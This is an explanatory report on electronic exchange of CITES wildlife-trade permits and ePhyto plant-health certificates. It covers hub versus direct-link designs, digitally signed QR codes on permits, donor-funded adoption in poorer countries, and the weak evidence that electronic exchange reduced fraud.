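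Security was another concern. On a direct link, TLS encryption protects a permit from sender to recipient. (The paper recommends "TLS 3.0 or later", although the newest version in 2018 was 1.3.) A hub has to decrypt the message and encrypt it again for the recipient, so somebody at the hub could read or change it in between. The ePhyto Hub has the same weakness.

About 100 countries have accepted that risk for plants. The UK told the CITES Secretariat that its international ePhyto exchanges had caused no data-sharing issues, under agreements that set out each side's data-protection duties. But this is one country's answer to a questionnaire, and the UK could not have reported tampering that nobody had noticed. Criminals may also have more to gain from a false permit for rhino horn than from a false certificate for roses. The ePhyto record shows that governments will tolerate an operator who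 can read their documents, but is weaker evidence that CITES permits would be safe with one.

Another concern was that some countries' laws allow government data only on servers under their own jurisdiction. Switzerland and the Secretariat feared that the Parties might negotiate for a long time and still end up with a hub that some of them could not use. Such laws have not prevented the ePhyto Hub from spreading, though they may be one reason why some registered countries do not yet exchange certificates.

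CITES has little evidence of its own on this point. When the Secretariat asked Parties in 2024 whether data-protection laws affected EPIX, only four replied. Singapore and the United States reported no significant difficulties with their national systems, and the UK had not implemented EPIX. Zimbabwe, which was still developing its permitting system, warned that its older computer systems might be open to attack, that traders' consent to share data through EPIX might conflict with national law, and that an outside service provider might need a licence and audits from the data-protection authority. This last requirement could complicate a foreign-run hub. The working group decided that it could not analyse the subject properly without a functioning exchange, so the Parties may not find out how serious the legal obstacles are until they have built one.

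Cost looks like the weakest objection to a CITES hub when compared with what ePhyto spent. Switzerland and the Secretariat expected a hub to need substantial money for development, operation, disaster recovery and management. The ePhyto project had a budget of about US$1.7 million. CITES's programme of work for 2026 costs about US$6.6 million, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025). A similar project would take about a quarter of that, which is a lot for a small treaty body but not for its member governments or a donor.

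The table comparing direct links with a hub also leaves out the considerable work of setting up agreements between countries. Elsewhere in the same paper, Switzerland and the Secretariat explain that two Management Authorities need a written agreement before they can replace paper permits. It should cover each side's responsibilities, the standards, testing, how long to keep permits, and who pays for what. A country with 50 regular trading partners would need 50 of these agreements. A hub would not remove all of this work, as ePhyto shows, but it would let countries share one set of technical and security rules.

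To reduce the cost of testing each link, Switzerland and the Secretariat proposed that a new country pass one central assessment, after which the others would accept its system without testing it themselves. Bryant Christie Inc. had made a similar argument to the IPPC. The assessment would need common test software and somebody to run it. The paper acknowledges that the Parties would have to agree on how to manage and fund this in the long run. A network of direct links would therefore also need a central service, though a smaller one than a hub.

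Their last major objection concerned governance. Government agencies would appoint the hub's operator and be fully responsible for what it did. They would need contracts covering security, liability and availability, and would have to audit the operator. The IPPC faced the same problem and gave the work to UNICC. The objection was reasonable, and CITES would have to do this work, but that does not mean the work could not succeed.

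CITES also considered a system that would need neither a hub nor separate links. In November 2018 the Technical University of Berlin and the company adesso Schweiz proposed using the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Users could have traced each permit through export, import and re-export, which would have made reused permits easier to spot. In 2019 the CITES Secretariat planned to explore the idea further, perhaps with a small trial.

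### Why ePhyto became a service

Part of the explanation is in the 2017 evaluation of the prototype, which cited the need for money and agreements as reasons against a CITES hub. The IPPC had an outside funder, the STDF, for its own hub, whereas CITES has depended on occasional contributions and has not spent them on a common exchange. In 2022 the CITES Secretariat estimated that the next round of work on risk assessment and electronic systems would cost US$425,200, all from outside its regular budget. The estimate covered studies, workshops, training, travel and interpretation, but not building or running an exchange.

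The rest of this explanation is inference. Once EPIX became a specification, it cost little because nobody had to operate it, but nobody had the job of connecting countries to it either. By contrast, UNICC has to keep the ePhyto Hub running and help new countries join. CITES had a working group that met between conferences, a Secretariat with many other duties, and a few governments willing to try a pilot.

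What each system offers a new country probably mattered even more. A country that adopts GeNS gets software for issuing certificates and a connection to every other country on the Hub. CITES had planned a similar combination in 2013, but the two parts became separate projects. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, produced the off-the-shelf permitting system, now called the eCITES BaseSolution, while the working group dealt with EPIX. By early 2025 UNCTAD had installed the BaseSolution in two countries, Mozambique and Sri Lanka. A Management Authority that adopts it can handle applications and permits more efficiently at home, but it still has to find another government that is ready to exchange permits. It has little reason to go first when every potential partner is in the same position.

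Demand also differs. Importers of flowers and fruit lose money when a certificate is late, and the Hub carries at least three million certificates a year. The Secretariat's study of 17 countries found that some CITES Parties issue so few permits that even a national online system may not yet be worth its cost. An exchange with other countries would be harder still to justify. But fraud seems to be a bigger concern with CITES permits than with plant certificates, which should have increased demand for a secure exchange, so lower volume can be only part of the explanation.

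CITES permits are also harder to make fully electronic. Several Parties worried that electronic permits would require digital signatures based on public-key cryptography, and many countries' laws do not recognize foreign signatures of this kind. The Secretariat largely resolved this by advising that a secure login and a record of who approved what could replace a handwritten signature. Endorsement at export has been harder to resolve. In 2022 the working group accepted that officials did not have to use a physical stamp, but it did not settle what should replace it. In 2025 some members worried that a variety of electronic endorsements would confuse border officials in importing countries. Sending permit data electronically saves less work if an official still has to stamp a paper permit before export.

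The decision to reject a hub probably explains only part of CITES's failure. UNEP-WCMC had built a prototype, but if the Parties had merely switched it on in 2018, few of them would have had a national system to connect to it. ePhyto probably spread because somebody paid for a complete service, including software for the countries that had none. A hub made this easier, since there was one thing to fund and one organization to run it. Direct links might have worked for CITES with similar support, though each new member would have had to do more before it could reach all the others.

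### The return of the hub

By 2025 the idea of a hub was back. Guidelines on barcodes in the Secretariat's February document suggested that five regional hubs, or one central hub, could manage the keys and access rights that inspectors would need. Later that year Switzerland and the UK submitted "A hub model for the exchange of CITES permits" to the Parties' conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. The European Commission's *Annex 2 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists the paper. Switzerland had helped to abandon the prototype and had then led the work on direct links, so its change of position is perhaps the best sign that supporters of direct links were disappointed with the results.

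The Commission recommended that the EU support the proposal, provided that any study took account of regional hubs that already existed or would exist before a global one opened. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Bahrain, supported by the United Arab Emirates and Russia, asked at the conference for the study to cover legal and cyber-security concerns and stressed that any hub should be voluntary. The Parties adopted the amended documents on 4 December 2025.

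The Parties did not agree to build anything. Paragraph (i) of Decision 20.129 instructs the Secretariat to assess whether a hub would be technically and financially feasible in the long term, but only if it can find money outside its regular budget. Under Decision 20.128, the Standing Committee will review the assessment and make recommendations to the next conference. Conferences take place every two to three years and the current budget runs to 2028, so the Parties will probably not decide on a hub before 2028, 15 years after they first asked for a clearing-house.

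In the meantime, the Standing Committee is also to continue work on EPIX standards. In Decision 20.127, the CITES Parties invite one another to use the EPIX guidelines, introduce electronic permits in phases, and keep reliable back-up systems. Neither decision mentions blockchain.

Switzerland has been involved in a pilot with the eCITES BaseSolution, using the latest version of the CITES data standard. The February 2025 document gives no results, but the Secretariat planned to use them to revise the EPIX guidelines if it could raise the money. A successful test could be more useful than the earlier one with France, because other countries can install the BaseSolution and would then have software that had already exchanged permits with a foreign system. Each country would still need agreements with its partners.

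The Parties have also invited one another to test barcodes on permits as an alternative to the physical endorsement. An inspector can check some kinds of barcode without electronic exchange between the two governments.

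## Signed barcodes on CITES permits

By 2020 some CITES Parties were printing QR codes on their permits. The Democratic Republic of the Congo introduced them that July, and Peru and Sri Lanka had them too, according to CITES's *Global workshop on modern customs procedures for improved control of trade* (2020). Countries used the codes differently, so the Secretariat studied practice in 15 countries and the European Union and drafted common guidelines, which CITES put to the Standing Committee in February 2025. The Secretariat found that officials cannot always get online when they process a permit.

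### Five things a code can hold

The guidelines compare five kinds of content. The cost ratings are the Secretariat's, which gives no amounts of money.

| What the code holds | What a successful scan shows | Internet connection | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link to the permit | Somebody has put this document online | Needed | Low |
| Link to a website that controls access | The website has a record of this permit | Needed | Low to medium |
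| Plain data | Somebody put this data in the code | Not needed | Medium |
| Signed data | The issuing authority signed exactly this data | Not needed | Medium to high |
| Verifiable credential | The issuing authority signed exactly this data | Preferable | Medium to high |

With the first option, the code opens a PDF of the permit. Suppose a smuggler forges a Congolese permit for 200 Grey Parrots, puts a PDF of the forgery online and prints a code that links to it. A Thai inspector who scans the code sees a PDF that matches the paper permit, because the smuggler made both, and may well conclude that the permit is genuine. The scan could even do harm if the inspector then looks less closely at the security stamp.

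Under the second option, the website asks for information, such as a user name and password, before it shows the permit. This identifies the inspector to the website, but the inspector still doesn't know who runs it. The smuggler can also build a page with a password box, and could keep any password the inspector types. The Secretariat warns that the extra sense of security could be counter-productive. An inspector can check the web address, but would need to know which address each country uses.

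A barcode containing plain data can be read without a connection. The data can follow the EPIX format, so the importing country's software can read the permit without anyone retyping it. But plain data provides no security, because a forger can encode false data just as easily.

The last two options add a digital signature. A verifiable credential is a newer format for signed statements, designed partly to let holders reveal only some of their details. That benefit seems small for a permit that prints all the details beside the code. The guidelines also contradict themselves. One passage says an inspector can check a credential offline, while another requires a connection to a public blockchain or a central registry.

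The Secretariat recommends signed data, after pilot projects. For countries that are not ready, it prefers the link to a controlled website.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number that an authority calculates from a document and a secret number, called the private key. The authority generates the private key together with a linked number, the public key, which it gives out. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to make one.

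To sign a permit, the authority's computer reduces the data to a short number called a hash, which changes if even one digit of the data changes. The computer then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.

RSA, a well-known method, can show this with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the permit's fingerprint is 5. The authority raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The inspector's device raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5. It also calculates the fingerprint of the data in the code. If that is also 5, the data is what the authority signed. If somebody has changed the data so that its fingerprint is 20, the two numbers do not match and the device rejects the code.

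A forger could easily break this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and working out the private key. Real RSA keys use a number more than 600 digits long, which nobody can factor in practice. Other signature methods use different mathematics but still pair a private key with a public one.

A digital signature is also valid only for the data that was signed. An official can sign an empty form by hand, and the former head of Guinea's Management Authority sold papers signed in advance. A digital signature on a blank permit would become invalid as soon as a buyer filled in the species.

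### The sample permit

The guidelines include a sample permit to export two wild anteaters to the fictional country of Utopia. Its QR code holds 22 fields. The first five are used to check the signature: the version of the signature standard, a web address and an identifier for the issuing authority, a number that probably identifies the authority's key, and the signature itself. The rest are a timestamp and 16 fields of permit data, including the permit number, expiry date, names and addresses, species, source and quantity.

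The Management Authority's system signs the permit data when it prints the permit. At the border, the inspector's app would do roughly the following:

1. Read the code and separate the signature from the permit data.
2. Find the authority's public key among those stored on the device.
3. Calculate the fingerprint of the data and check the signature against it.
4. Show the permit data on the screen.

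The inspector then compares the screen with the paper and the animals.

Suppose Lotus wants to ship 20 anteaters. If it changes the printed 2 to 20, the signature still passes the check, because the barcode contains the original data. The screen shows 2, so an inspector who reads it will catch the change, but one who looks only for a green tick will not. If Lotus makes a new barcode with the quantity 20 and copies the old signature into it, the fingerprint no longer matches and the app rejects the permit.

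Lotus could also generate its own key pair and sign the false data with it. The app would then reject the permit only because the key isn't the authority's. The web address in the code is therefore a possible weak point, because if the app fetched public keys from it, Lotus could supply its own address and key, as in the fake-website trick. The app should accept keys only from a trusted list set in advance.

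The sample also shows, probably by accident, that a permit can have a valid signature and still break the rules. Its timestamp is 27 August 2023 and it expires on 1 January 2025, but a CITES export permit may last at most six months. If the timestamp is the date of issue, the permit is invalid, yet its signature would pass. Developers could easily program an app to check the dates as well.

The guidelines call this option "encrypted data with a digital signature", but the data can be signed without being encrypted. There is little reason to encrypt data that anyone can read on the paper permit, and the Secretariat notes that encryption would require all Parties to use the same app.

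Printing the code is a smaller problem. A signed code has to hold the whole permit, so it is denser than a code that holds only a link. The guidelines set a minimum size of 2 by 2 centimetres and describe four levels of error correction, which let a scanner restore between 7% and 30% of a damaged code. More correction makes the code larger. A permit that travels with live animals probably needs the 25% level, which the Secretariat suggests for documents that may suffer wear.

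### Withdrawal, reuse and endorsement

A printed code cannot change, so if the Management Authority withdraws the anteater permit the next day, the signature will still pass the check. The app can reject an expired permit because the code contains the expiry date, but the inspector needs another source to learn of a withdrawal.

The signature also doesn't prevent reuse. A photocopied QR code scans like the original, so Lotus could print the permit twice and send two anteaters through each of two ports. An inspector has some chance of spotting a copy of a stamped paper permit, so signed codes could make reuse easier if countries came to rely on them alone. The 2020 workshop concluded that where applicants print their own permits, authorities must take measures to stop them from using a permit more than once. According to CITES (2025), the Philippines began letting applicants print their own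 permits in December 2024, for exports of one butterfly species.

CITES commissioned its barcode study partly to find a substitute for endorsement at export. But the authority creates the signed code before Customs has seen the shipment, so the code cannot record that an officer inspected the animals or how many actually left. The sample's field for the total exported also contains 2, but the authority fills it in when it issues the permit. The study concluded that barcodes alone are not enough to authenticate or endorse a permit.

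A good substitute for the stamped endorsement would be useful. A UK Border Force official told the 2020 workshop that missing endorsements were a common mistake and made extra work for the importing country. At the same workshop, Switzerland suggested that Customs record the endorsement in the Management Authority's system, where a foreign authority could look it up by scanning a QR code. This would help prevent permits from being reused, but only if the inspector could get online.

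Customs could instead print a second signed code after the inspection, containing the actual quantity, the date and the customs declaration number. The guidelines do not propose this, though they allow more than one code on a permit. An inspector could check this code offline, and anyone who reused it would have to explain why the date and declaration number belonged to an earlier shipment. However, Customs offices would also need signing keys.

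A country could also put a link to its live permit record inside the signed data. The inspector would then know that the web address came from the authority and, when online, could check whether the permit had been withdrawn or already used. This would probably be the safest design, but the authority would have to run a reliable server as well as manage its keys.

### Public keys from 184 authorities

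An inspector's app needs the right public key to check the anteater permit. According to the guidelines, there are 184 Management Authorities, some with more than one issuing office. If each authority sent its key to every other, that would take 184 × 183 = 33,672 deliveries, not counting Customs agencies or replacement keys. The Secretariat suggests regional or global hubs for exchanging keys, which outside companies could run under the authorities' supervision. With one global hub, each authority would submit its keys once and every inspection agency would collect a single list.

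CITES could publish its list of public keys, since a smuggler can do no harm with a public key. The guidelines instead treat the keys as something to distribute to authorized users, much like passwords, which makes the job look harder than it is. CITES would need to ensure that each key on the list belongs to the authority named. Anyone who slipped in a false Congolese key could sign as many Congolese permits as they liked, and inspectors everywhere would accept them.

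Countries would therefore have to trust the operator of a key hub, but less than they trust the operator of the ePhyto Hub, because the key hub's operator would never handle the permits. A failure of a day or two would matter little, since inspectors could keep using the keys they already had.

A thief who stole an authority's private key could do as much damage as someone with an endless supply of blank forms. The authority would have to cancel the key and tell every inspector. It would also have to reissue the permits it had signed with that key, because the thief could backdate forged ones. So an "offline" app would still need to go online regularly, perhaps once a day, to update its keys. The same update could include the numbers of withdrawn permits.

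CITES already has the beginnings of such a list. Parties send the Secretariat specimen signatures of their officials. In its guidance on electronic signatures, CITES also asks for copies of every valid electronic signature and immediate notice when a user is no longer authenticated. The Secretariat could collect public keys much the same way, though it would need staff and a secure system to do it well.

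### Trials since the 2025 conference

In December 2025, the CITES Parties invited one another to test barcodes and asked each country to tell the Secretariat which security features and standards its QR codes use. Under a companion decision, the Standing Committee is to monitor the pilots and report to the next conference.

Hong Kong introduced QR codes soon afterwards, on all permits issued from 1 February 2026. The codes use the controlled-website option. According to CITES (2026), each code opens a Hong Kong government webpage that shows the permit's status and details, with a green tick if the authority issued the permit. The inspector compares these details with the paper permit.

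Hong Kong has reduced the risk of fake pages in two ways. The verification page's address ends in the government's own domain, which an outsider would find hard to obtain. An inspector can also type in the site's address instead of scanning the code, then enter the permit number and a security code from the corner of the paper. This is safer than scanning if the inspector gets the address from the CITES notice and not from the permit. Unlike a signed code, the page can also show a change of status after the permit is printed, though the notice does not mention a status for used permits. The notice also does not mention endorsement at export, so Hong Kong's codes seem to be meant for checking authenticity and not for replacing the Customs stamp.

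Hong Kong could presumably have afforded signed codes, but it may have chosen a web page because that requires less of other countries. An inspector anywhere can open the page with an ordinary phone and an internet connection, but would need a suitable app and Hong Kong's public key to check a signed code.

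## Adoption in poorer states

A QR code like Hong Kong's needs a database of permits, and most CITES Parties do not have one. CITES reported to its Standing Committee that, of the 163 Parties that replied to a UN survey in 2023, 33 had partly working electronic systems and another 14 were planning one. The other 116, or 71%, had no system and apparently no plan for one. No system counted as complete, because a complete system had to exchange permits with other countries. A country that issued every permit online but did not exchange them would have counted as partial.

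The UN repeated the survey in 2025, this time asking separately whether traders could apply for permits online, whether the authority issued them online, and whether the country exchanged permit data with others, according to CITES's *United Nations Global Survey on Digital and Sustainable Trade Facilitation 2025* (2025). The UN planned to publish the results that July (CITES, 2025), so the 2023 figures are at least one survey old. The newer answers may also have problems. Some Parties did not name their country, and CITES had to ask them to resubmit (CITES, 2025). A trade or customs ministry usually coordinates each country's reply, and it may know little about the permit office.

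### Who uses the ePhyto Hub

About a third of the countries registered for ePhyto do not yet exchange certificates. In April 2021 the share was nearly half, with 92 countries connected to the Hub and only 50 exchanging certificates regularly. Countries have to test their connection after registering, and IPPC (2024) counted 39 that were doing so at the end of 2023.

The best evidence on who uses the Hub comes from the tables the IPPC uses to calculate each country's suggested contribution. IPPC (2026) lists the exchanges of 103 countries and territories between December 2024 and November 2025. Adding up these exchanges by income group gives the following totals.

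| Income group | Countries and territories | Exchanges | Share of exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 46 | 2,630,000 | 55.9% |
| Upper-middle | 28 | 1,237,000 | 26.3% |
| Lower-middle | 17 | 780,000 | 16.6% |
| Low, or on the UN's list of least developed countries | 12 | 58,000 | 1.2% |

Uganda accounts for more than half of the exchanges in the poorest group. Six of the 12 countries had fewer than 100 exchanges each, including Zambia with three, Angola with two and Nepal with none. Many other poor countries, such as Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, do not appear in the table.

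The poorest group has also fallen behind. Between 2023 and 2025, total exchanges rose by 78%, from about 2.6 million to 4.7 million, while those of the same 12 countries fell from about 73,000 to 58,000. The fall came from Nepal, which went from 19,373 exchanges to none, and Uganda, which went from 44,130 to 30,553. The other ten countries nearly tripled their combined total, but from a very low base.

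Income only partly explains adoption, though. Kenya had 228,423 ePhyto exchanges, more than France or Germany and 76 times as many as Canada. Japan had fewer than 10,000. Kenya, Morocco and South Africa account for about four-fifths of Africa's exchanges. A country with a large trade in perishable goods has good reason to adopt ePhyto even if it is fairly poor, while a rich country with a working paper system can wait.

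These totals count each certificate once for the sender and once for the receiver, so they do not show whether a country mainly sends or mainly receives. The difference matters for a poorer state such as Samoa, which in early 2023 sent ePhytos to New Zealand, the United States and Fiji but received them only from Australia. Its exporters could benefit from the system, but its inspectors still had to check paper certificates from every other country.

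### Uganda and Samoa

Pogorelsky chose these two countries as case studies for the 2023 evaluation and visited each for three days. He interviewed officials and a handful of exporters, so his accounts are good evidence of how the work had changed but weaker evidence of how much time or money the change saved.

Uganda already had a national system, but it was unusable, so the NPPO issued certificates on official paper that was slow to procure. Ugandan officials learned about ePhyto on an IPPC-sponsored trip to the United States and decided to adopt GeNS, the ready-made web application. Outside organizations helped with equipment, and Uganda paid for the rest. The IPPC's staff and its regional coordinator gave advice, and UNICC's help desk was available around the clock. Uganda also had officials who understood computer systems, which Pogorelsky considered a key requirement for success.

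Ugandan exporters found the new system quicker and more reliable, and the NPPO could find and analyse its own records more easily. Officials sometimes noticed errors while the goods were still in transit. Uganda had gone fully electronic in the sense that it issued every certificate through GeNS, but exporters still sent a signed and stamped printout with every shipment of flowers. It is unclear why Uganda's electronic exchanges fell so much after 2023. Exports may have dropped, or some of the trade may have gone back to paper.

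Samoa had more help but benefited less from the system. As one of the three pilot countries in the project that built the Hub, it received substantial technical support and small grants for computers. By 2023 it issued nearly all its certificates through GeNS. Officials reported that paperwork errors now delayed far fewer shipments to countries that accepted ePhytos, and possibly none.

But Samoa still had too few computers, especially at the airport. The internet connection at the quarantine service's headquarters was intermittent, and inspectors often had to use their own phones and mobile data. Samoa's position in the Pacific caused further trouble, because UNICC's updates slowed the system down during Samoan working hours, and the help desk usually took a day or more to solve a problem. (In Uganda, by contrast, officials thought the support was excellent.)

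Samoa also has few regular exporters. Most people who need a certificate are sending goods to family or friends abroad, perhaps only once. Training them to use a website makes little sense, so an official has to enter the details. Even commercial exporters seldom used the online portal. Samoa had 12,085 exchanges in 2023 and 10,723 in the later period, so the system had probably reached most of the trade it easily could.

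### Ghana, Sri Lanka, Mozambique and the Cook Islands

Ghana and Sri Lanka were the other two pilot countries, and the STDF was again the main funder. All three pilots started slightly late because the IPPC first waited for UNCTAD to propose a system based on UNCTAD's own software, and the proposal never came. Ghana then had further complications getting GeNS to work, which Pogorelsky does not explain. He did not visit Ghana because its NPPO was already busy with related work. Ghana was sending and receiving ePhytos by 2023, but it had only 3,240 exchanges in the latest figures, compared with 29,290 for neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

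Sri Lanka did much better. Its exchanges rose from 31,685 in 2023 to 55,629, and in 2026 it began work on its own national system, according to IPPC's *ePhyto Steering Group Meeting* (2026), the May minutes of the group that oversees ePhyto. A country may therefore start with GeNS and later outgrow it.

Sri Lanka also has the eCITES BaseSolution, the ready-made CITES permitting system, and so does Mozambique. Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States paid UNCTAD to maintain and develop this software. Neither Sri Lanka nor Mozambique has a partner to exchange permits with yet, although Sri Lanka's plant-health officials already exchange certificates through the Hub. Mozambique has electronic CITES permits but does not appear among the Hub's users, so one national agency can adopt an electronic system without the other.

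An electronic permitting system can be useful even without foreign partners, because much of the work of getting a certificate takes place between a trader and an office in the same country. Vanuatu was not among the Hub's users in 2023 or 2025, but UNCTAD reported that handling plant, animal and food-safety requirements electronically had cut paper use there by 88% and trips by 76%.

The IPPC presents the Cook Islands as an example of a small state that has gained from ePhyto. According to its March 2026 update, they exchanged more than 2,400 ePhytos in 2025 and added France and the United States as partners. But the IPPC's contribution table lists only 663 for almost the same period, and 525 for 2023. The table counts each certificate once, even if a country sends it several times, which may explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. If the lower figure is right, use has grown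 only modestly since 2023. The IPPC does not say who paid to connect the Cook Islands, but they owe no contribution to the Hub because they are a lower-middle-income country with few exchanges.

### The launches of 2026

Angola began exchanging certificates through GeNS in early 2026, with support from the Dutch government under Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme. Mauritania followed. STDF's *Summary Report of the 12th Virtual Meeting* (2025) describes earlier training for traders in Mauritania by the Global Alliance for Trade Facilitation, a partnership of donor governments and businesses.

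Liberia and Sierra Leone have taken longer. Sweden's development agency, Sida, is paying for their systems, and the Global Alliance is setting them up. The IPPC announced the launches in March 2026, but in May it still expected both countries to go live "soon", once training was complete. In June the Global Alliance was still helping with software and training, according to STDF. The same Swedish funding is meant to cover systems in Benin, Cabo Verde, Congo-Brazzaville and one more African country.

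Other donors are funding projects elsewhere in Africa. The European Commission's four-year project in five Central African countries includes buying computers and training staff. Germany's development agency, GIZ, is paying to adapt the software for Somalia. These projects may greatly increase the number of countries exchanging certificates, but it will take a few years of exchange figures to tell whether they helped trade much.

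In March 2026, many African governments were still deciding between GeNS and a national system, while Rwanda had chosen its own, according to that month's minutes, IPPC's *ePhyto Steering Group Meeting* (2026). A national system can connect to the country's tax and customs software and take payments, but it costs far more than GeNS. Pogorelsky found that building one often cost more than the US$1.7 million project that produced both the Hub and GeNS. Germany, which can afford its own system, is considering replacing it with TRACES, the EU's shared system.

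### Law, equipment, staff and payment

The legal status of electronic certificates has been one of the larger obstacles to ePhyto. If a country's law requires a signed paper certificate, its officials cannot rely on an electronic one, and the legislature may have to change the law before they can. An exporter can also lose the benefit of ePhyto if the law in the buyer's country requires paper. Donors can pay for legal advice, but they can do little to speed up legislation.

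Digital signatures add to the difficulty. GeNS can attach them to certificates, but a country can use them only after a certification authority confirms who is signing. The IPPC's February 2026 minutes, *ePhyto Steering Group Meeting* (2026), describe this as "incredibly challenging" in some countries because of the authority's requirements and checks. The European Commission offered to show the IPPC the simpler process that TRACES uses.

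A more basic problem is the lack of computers, which the same minutes describe as a major barrier in some countries. Even with GeNS, officials need a device and a reliable connection. Inspectors work at farms, ports and airports, so a desktop computer at headquarters is not enough. In 2023 Samoan officials asked for a better mobile app and a way to work offline. Equipment also wears out, and a donor's project may have ended by then.

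Poorer states also lose trained staff. Before the Hub existed, the Netherlands helped both Kenya and neighbouring Ethiopia to develop electronic certificates. Ethiopia's trial ran into trouble because trained people left, the server was in a poor location, and there were too few technicians to support it. Kenya is now one of the Hub's largest users, while Ethiopia, which also exports cut flowers, still does not appear in the IPPC's table. Staffing probably explains only part of the difference, but Uganda's success with its own technicians suggests that it matters a lot.

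Many traders also have to pay for the certificate in person. Every NPPO that Pogorelsky interviewed charged a fee, and GeNS could not take payments because countries use too many different payment systems for one application to support. A Samoan exporter could apply from home but had to travel to the quarantine service's headquarters to pay. Samoan officials and exporters considered this the largest remaining barrier to trade in the system. In April 2023 UNICC added a way to attach a PDF receipt to an application, but this helps only traders who can already pay online elsewhere.

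Traders save a lot of time when they can avoid the trip. One person told Pogorelsky that the time needed to get a certificate had fallen from three or four hours to less than 20 minutes.

Finally, some countries issue so few documents that an electronic system is poor value. The IPPC cites a study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that puts the saving from ePhyto at between US$3.70 and US$83.50 per shipment. A country with 300 shipments a year would save between about US$1,100 and US$25,000. That might justify a few computers and an internet connection for GeNS. But a national system costing US$1.7 million would take almost 70 years to pay for itself even at the highest saving, without counting maintenance. The government also has to buy the computers, while much of the saving probably goes to traders.

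The problem is worse for CITES, since some Parties issue very few permits. The Secretariat suggests that countries build electronic permits into their national single windows, the websites through which traders submit all their import and export documents. This seems sensible, because the permit office then shares the cost with Customs and other agencies. However, the office also has to wait for the single window, and the government may put the office's needs last when deciding what to build.

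### How much depended on donors

Pogorelsky concluded that ePhyto would probably not be very far along in developing countries without support from outside organizations. The World Bank helped Côte d'Ivoire, Fiji and Nepal, among others. The Global Alliance helped Morocco first, then Colombia, Ecuador, Jordan, Madagascar, Senegal and Thailand.

The exchange figures give this view some support. Nine of these ten countries used the Hub more in 2025 than in 2023; the exception, Nepal, had no exchanges. Thailand's exchanges rose from 2,580 to 20,875 and Ecuador's from 16,087 to 109,074. The ten countries' combined exchanges grew by 74%, about as fast as the Hub as a whole, so the countries that donors helped have at least kept up. But donors may well have picked countries that were likely to succeed, and nobody can observe how those countries would have done without help.

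Uganda is the best counterexample because it paid for most of the work itself, but it still relied on donated equipment, free software and an IPPC-sponsored trip. Few low-income countries have followed it. Pogorelsky's conclusion seems right for most low-income countries, though the STDF commissioned his evaluation and many of his interviewees worked for organizations that supported ePhyto.

Connecting a country is also easier than keeping it using the system. Pogorelsky found that most NPPOs in developing countries lacked the money and staff to maintain their side of the system alone. Nepal's exchanges stopped after the World Bank helped it connect, though the reason is not clear. In February 2026 the IPPC noted that use had also declined in the Philippines, possibly because of technical problems or because officials did not know how to use some functions. The IPPC now plans regular training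 and closer monitoring of countries that are already connected.

### Trading on paper with countries that have gone electronic

A country that has not connected can still export plants, but its traders have to use paper certificates, and importing countries may accept only originals. The United States accepted electronic copies until the end of September 2022 but has since accepted only originals or ePhytos, according to Seed World's *APHIS Will No Longer Accept Unoriginal Electronic Phytosanitary Certificates and Forms*. When the exporting country is connected, the two governments handle the certificate and the importer only declares that an ePhyto exists. Until Liberia's system goes live, its exporters have to get a signed original to the US port.

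Mistakes also cost exporters more when certificates are on paper. If US officials find the wrong botanical name on an ePhyto, the exporting NPPO can send a replacement almost at once, but a paper replacement has to travel by courier while the goods wait. One person Pogorelsky interviewed estimated that such delays could cost from hundreds to thousands of dollars in storage, late-delivery penalties and lost value, and perishable goods may be a total loss. Larger exporters can absorb such a loss occasionally, but it could take away a small farmer's entire profit for the season.

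As more countries connect, those still using paper may be at a growing disadvantage. Buyers may prefer suppliers whose certificates arrive early and without errors, and border staff may become less used to handling paper. In 2015 the IPPC expected that countries without electronic certificates could lose market share this way. There is little evidence yet that this has happened, and the US rule at least keeps the market open to them.

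Countries that exchange electronic plant-health certificates (ePhytos) still need paper ones. APHIS's *Trading Partners Participating in Electronic Phytosanitary Certification*, the US government's list of these countries, says that a country marked "Yes" may still not send an ePhyto for a given shipment, because of an outage or the limits of its system. In May 2026 the United States was not receiving any ePhytos from the Netherlands, the Hub's second-largest user. Cargo Systems Messaging Service, the bulletin that US Customs sends to importers, says that a signed paper form is still acceptable from a participating country.

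Running paper and electronic systems together reduces the savings, since NPPOs have to keep stocks of official paper and train staff in two procedures. Printing a back-up copy costs exporters little, and exporters in Samoa thought it well worth doing to avoid having a shipment held. The larger burden falls on the importing country's inspectors. If every shipment from a certain country came with an ePhyto, an inspector could reject a paper certificate from there on sight. Now, a missing ePhyto may mean that the exporting country's system is down, the official who issued the certificate used paper, or somebody forged it.

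## How much fraud has electronic exchange prevented?

The only published estimate seems to come from the 2023 evaluation of ePhyto, for which Pogorelsky interviewed people who thought attempted fraud had fallen by over 75% since the system was introduced. The estimate covers only plant-health certificates, and nobody seems to have checked it against counts of forged certificates.

### Where the 75% comes from

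Pogorelsky read more than 70 documents, interviewed more than 50 people and visited Uganda and Samoa. He had no control group, because the IPPC had introduced ePhyto everywhere in much the same way, without a trial. He therefore used contribution analysis, which meant setting out how the system was supposed to produce each benefit, then asking whether the documents and interviews supported that account. He explains that this can make a conclusion plausible but cannot prove it.

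The estimate is also vague. Pogorelsky notes that the level of fraud before ePhyto varied by country but gives no baselines. Without one, a 75% fall could mean a drop from 40 forged certificates to 10 or from 4,000 to 1,000. He also doesn't say how many people gave the estimate or what period it covers. "Attempted fraud" also includes successful attempts, which the interviewees could not have counted.

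Few of Pogorelsky's interviewees were in a position to know. Of the 53 people listed, about 18 appear to have worked for national plant-health agencies, 12 of them in Uganda or Samoa. Most of the others worked for exporters, donors or international organizations, and would seldom see a forged certificate.

The evidence from Samoa is particularly weak. One inspector said the "majority" of incoming certificates had been fraudulent under the paper system. The inspectors agreed that forgery did not generally happen with ePhyto, but they could not name any forgery the system had exposed. Samoa was receiving ePhytos only from Australia at the time, so electronic exchange cannot have removed most of the fraud the inspector described unless most of the forgeries had been of Australian certificates.

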